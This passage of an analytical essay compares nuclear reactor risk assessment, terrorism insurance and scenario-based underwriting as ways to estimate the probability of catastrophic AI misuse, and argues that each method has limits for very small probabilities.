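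The longer record is fairly consistent with WASH-1400. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 8%, and the chance of two or more would be 26%. The record is much less consistent with the industry's view that the study was 12 times too pessimistic. If that view were right, the chance of even two accidents would be less than 1%.

Observing hundreds of reactors over about 70 years has also made it possible to distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one ten times larger or smaller. At 1 in 1,000, the world should have had about 20 accidents. At 1 in 100,000, the chance of three or more would be about 1 in 900. But the record can't show whether the average rate is above or below 1 in 10,000, since at exactly that rate the chance of three or more accidents would be 32%.

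The record is an average over many designs and decades, so it doesn't confirm the estimate for any one plant. It also says almost nothing about the study's smaller probabilities. An accident that kills more than ten people quickly should happen once in 3 million reactor-years according to WASH-1400, so 20,000 reactor-years would probably contain none even if the true rate were ten times higher. (Chernobyl killed about 30 people within months, but the study did not cover its design.)

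### What reactors have that frontier AI lacks

Near misses provide some of the missing evidence. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes how analysts score them. If a plant finds that an emergency pump has been broken for six months, analysts set that pump's chance of working to zero and recalculate the risk of core damage. Suppose that risk is 1 in 20,000 per year with the pump and 1 in 2,000 without it. Six months without the pump then added about 1 in 4,400 to that year's risk, which shows a regulator that the failure deserves attention even though no accident happened.

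This works because operators report such faults and the model already includes the pump. The table compares these and other conditions with those for AI misuse.

| Condition | Nuclear reactors | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar units | Hundreds of reactors, each adding a year of experience every year | Many copies of a few models, which share the same flaws |
| Component data | Failure rates for pumps, valves and switches | Success rates for a few steps of an attack, mostly on test ranges |
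| Reported near misses | Plants report faults to a regulator | Developers see only the misuse they detect, and none on downloaded models |
| Stable designs | A plant runs for decades with gradual changes | New models every few months |
| Passive hazards | A valve does not look for the weakest point in the plant | Attackers do |

Cybercrime partly meets the second and third conditions, but neither cybercrime nor bioterrorism meets the last two. Those two are also the hardest to meet by collecting more data, which can soon go out of date.

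Even in the nuclear industry, risk estimates depend on designs staying stable. The NRC study warned readers not to multiply its result by 1,000 to predict the risk from the 1,000 reactors then expected by 2000, because plants built over the next 25 years would be different.

Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. A reactor, for example, has emergency cooling and a containment building regardless of its calculated risk. Developers can't yet give comparable guarantees for AI systems, because their internal logic comes from training and nobody fully understands it.

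### Bands instead of points

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) tried to apply the method to AI. They trace each path from hazard to harm, as nuclear engineers do, but accept that a neural network doesn't break down into parts with known failure rates. They compare the task to modeling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation."

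In their procedure, assessors start from aspects of an AI system, such as its abilities, knowledge and the tools it can use, and ask what harm each could lead to. They then trace the causal steps in both directions, from the system to society and back. For each scenario they choose a band for likelihood and another for severity, each covering roughly an order of magnitude. To choose the likelihood band, they split the scenario into parts that are easier to judge, compare these with reference examples on a scale, and write down the evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

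Bands are a sensible way to avoid false precision, and the written assumptions let a reviewer find the weak step. But a tenfold band is still a fairly precise claim. Suppose an assessor's true uncertainty interval spans a factor of 100, like the widest intervals in NUREG-1150. Even if the central estimate fell in the middle of a band, the risk would have about a 40% chance of being outside that band. Most of the AI estimates so far have intervals spanning factors of 70 to several hundred, so the assessor would need to mark two or three bands. Wisakanto and colleagues call for margins to allow for dangers nobody has thought of, but AI has no record like that of reactors from which to work out how large the margins should be.

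### Insurance against attackers

Terrorism insurers face a problem closer to AI misuse, because attacks are rare, the worst ones have no precedent, and attackers can respond to defenses. After September 11, 2001, many people thought the risk was uninsurable. The US government responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires certain insurers to offer cover and makes the government pay most of the losses above a threshold. The government later recovers some or all of that money through surcharges on premiums.

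The Treasury has also collected loss estimates from insurers since 2016, in a yearly exercise called a data call. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) explains that officials describe in detail an attack that has never happened, and insurers calculate what they would have to pay. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that hits data centers in Virginia with a malware attack on a large cloud provider, which takes up to a week to restore service. At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond. In one modeled attack on nuclear plants, losses exceeded $240 billion.

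That is far more organized than anything for AI, but the main question is how much the attack would cost, not how likely it is. If a $240 billion attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $24 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $240 million a year. The insurers' answers about losses would not show which probability is right.

### Writing disasters, then estimating them

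Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, proposed adding the missing probability in a paper that preceded *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025). *Dark Speculation* divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Analysts who study only the past ignore the last two groups. The paper proposes writing scenarios continually to move events out of the third group, and having professional underwriters put numbers on each scenario.

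An agency would write a detailed scenario of an AI catastrophe and send it to underwriters. The underwriters would estimate its probability over a set period and the loss if it happened, while learning from real events. The agency would combine their answers, publish the scenario with the updated estimate, and start another scenario. The paper recommends keeping the writers independent of the underwriters, which should help with the anchoring that made the responses of Righetti's reviewers hard to interpret.

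Writing scenarios can help find paths that a risk model omits. Someone asked to write about people with unfiltered access to a model might well have thought of Anthropic's contractors. Adding detail makes a scenario's losses easier to calculate, but its probability becomes harder to use. A bomb at a specific street corner on a specific morning has almost no chance of happening exactly as written, so underwriters have to judge a whole class of similar attacks. If writers produced 1,000 scenarios that didn't overlap, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million, their combined probability would be 1 in 10,000. If those scenarios made up only a tenth of the real danger, the full probability would be 1 in 1,000, and there is no way to count the scenarios that nobody has written.

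In their 2026 article, Carpenter and colleagues argue that the government should start such a program for AI now. The terrorism program costs $4 million to $7 million a year, and more than 700 insurers took part in 2017. They concede that AI disasters, unlike most terrorist attacks, could be global and could set each other off, but they think practice is the only way to find out whether the approach works for AI. They also expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible scenarios. This is doubtful if the new program copies the old one, because insurers who estimate only losses don't say which scenarios are implausible. The case that the program would improve loss estimates and help people notice countermeasures early is much stronger.

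### What a price shows

Regulators can't avoid this work by inferring the probability of extreme AI harm from what insurers charge, because almost no such prices exist. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* reports that the market can't currently provide liability insurance for these risks and proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster happens. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers lack data on how often losses occur and how large they are. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that AI policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates, but it treats catastrophic risks separately.

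Even a real price wouldn't demonstrate a probability this small, because an insurer charges for its expenses and the capital it must keep ready as well as for expected losses. If it covers a $1 billion loss and keeping that money available costs 1% a year, the annual premium would include $10 million for capital alone.

| Annual probability of the loss | Expected loss | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $10,000 | $10.01 million |
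| 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 | $10.1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | $11 million |

A hundredfold difference in risk changes the premium by about 10%, which a small change in the cost of capital could hide. Anyone who mistook the premium for the expected loss would conclude that the risk was about 1 in 100. An insurer with many unrelated policies can use the same capital for several of them, which lowers the cost, but an AI catastrophe might hit many policyholders at once. A government backstop distorts the premium downward, because private premiums then don't have to cover the largest losses.

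Prices can reveal probabilities when people settle the bets often. Lewis and colleagues gave the example of horse races, where final odds agree remarkably well with long-run results. Bettors who misjudge horses lose money every week and either learn or stop. But an underwriter who charges for a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year when it is really 1 in 1,000 has a 97% chance of working for 30 years without a single claim.
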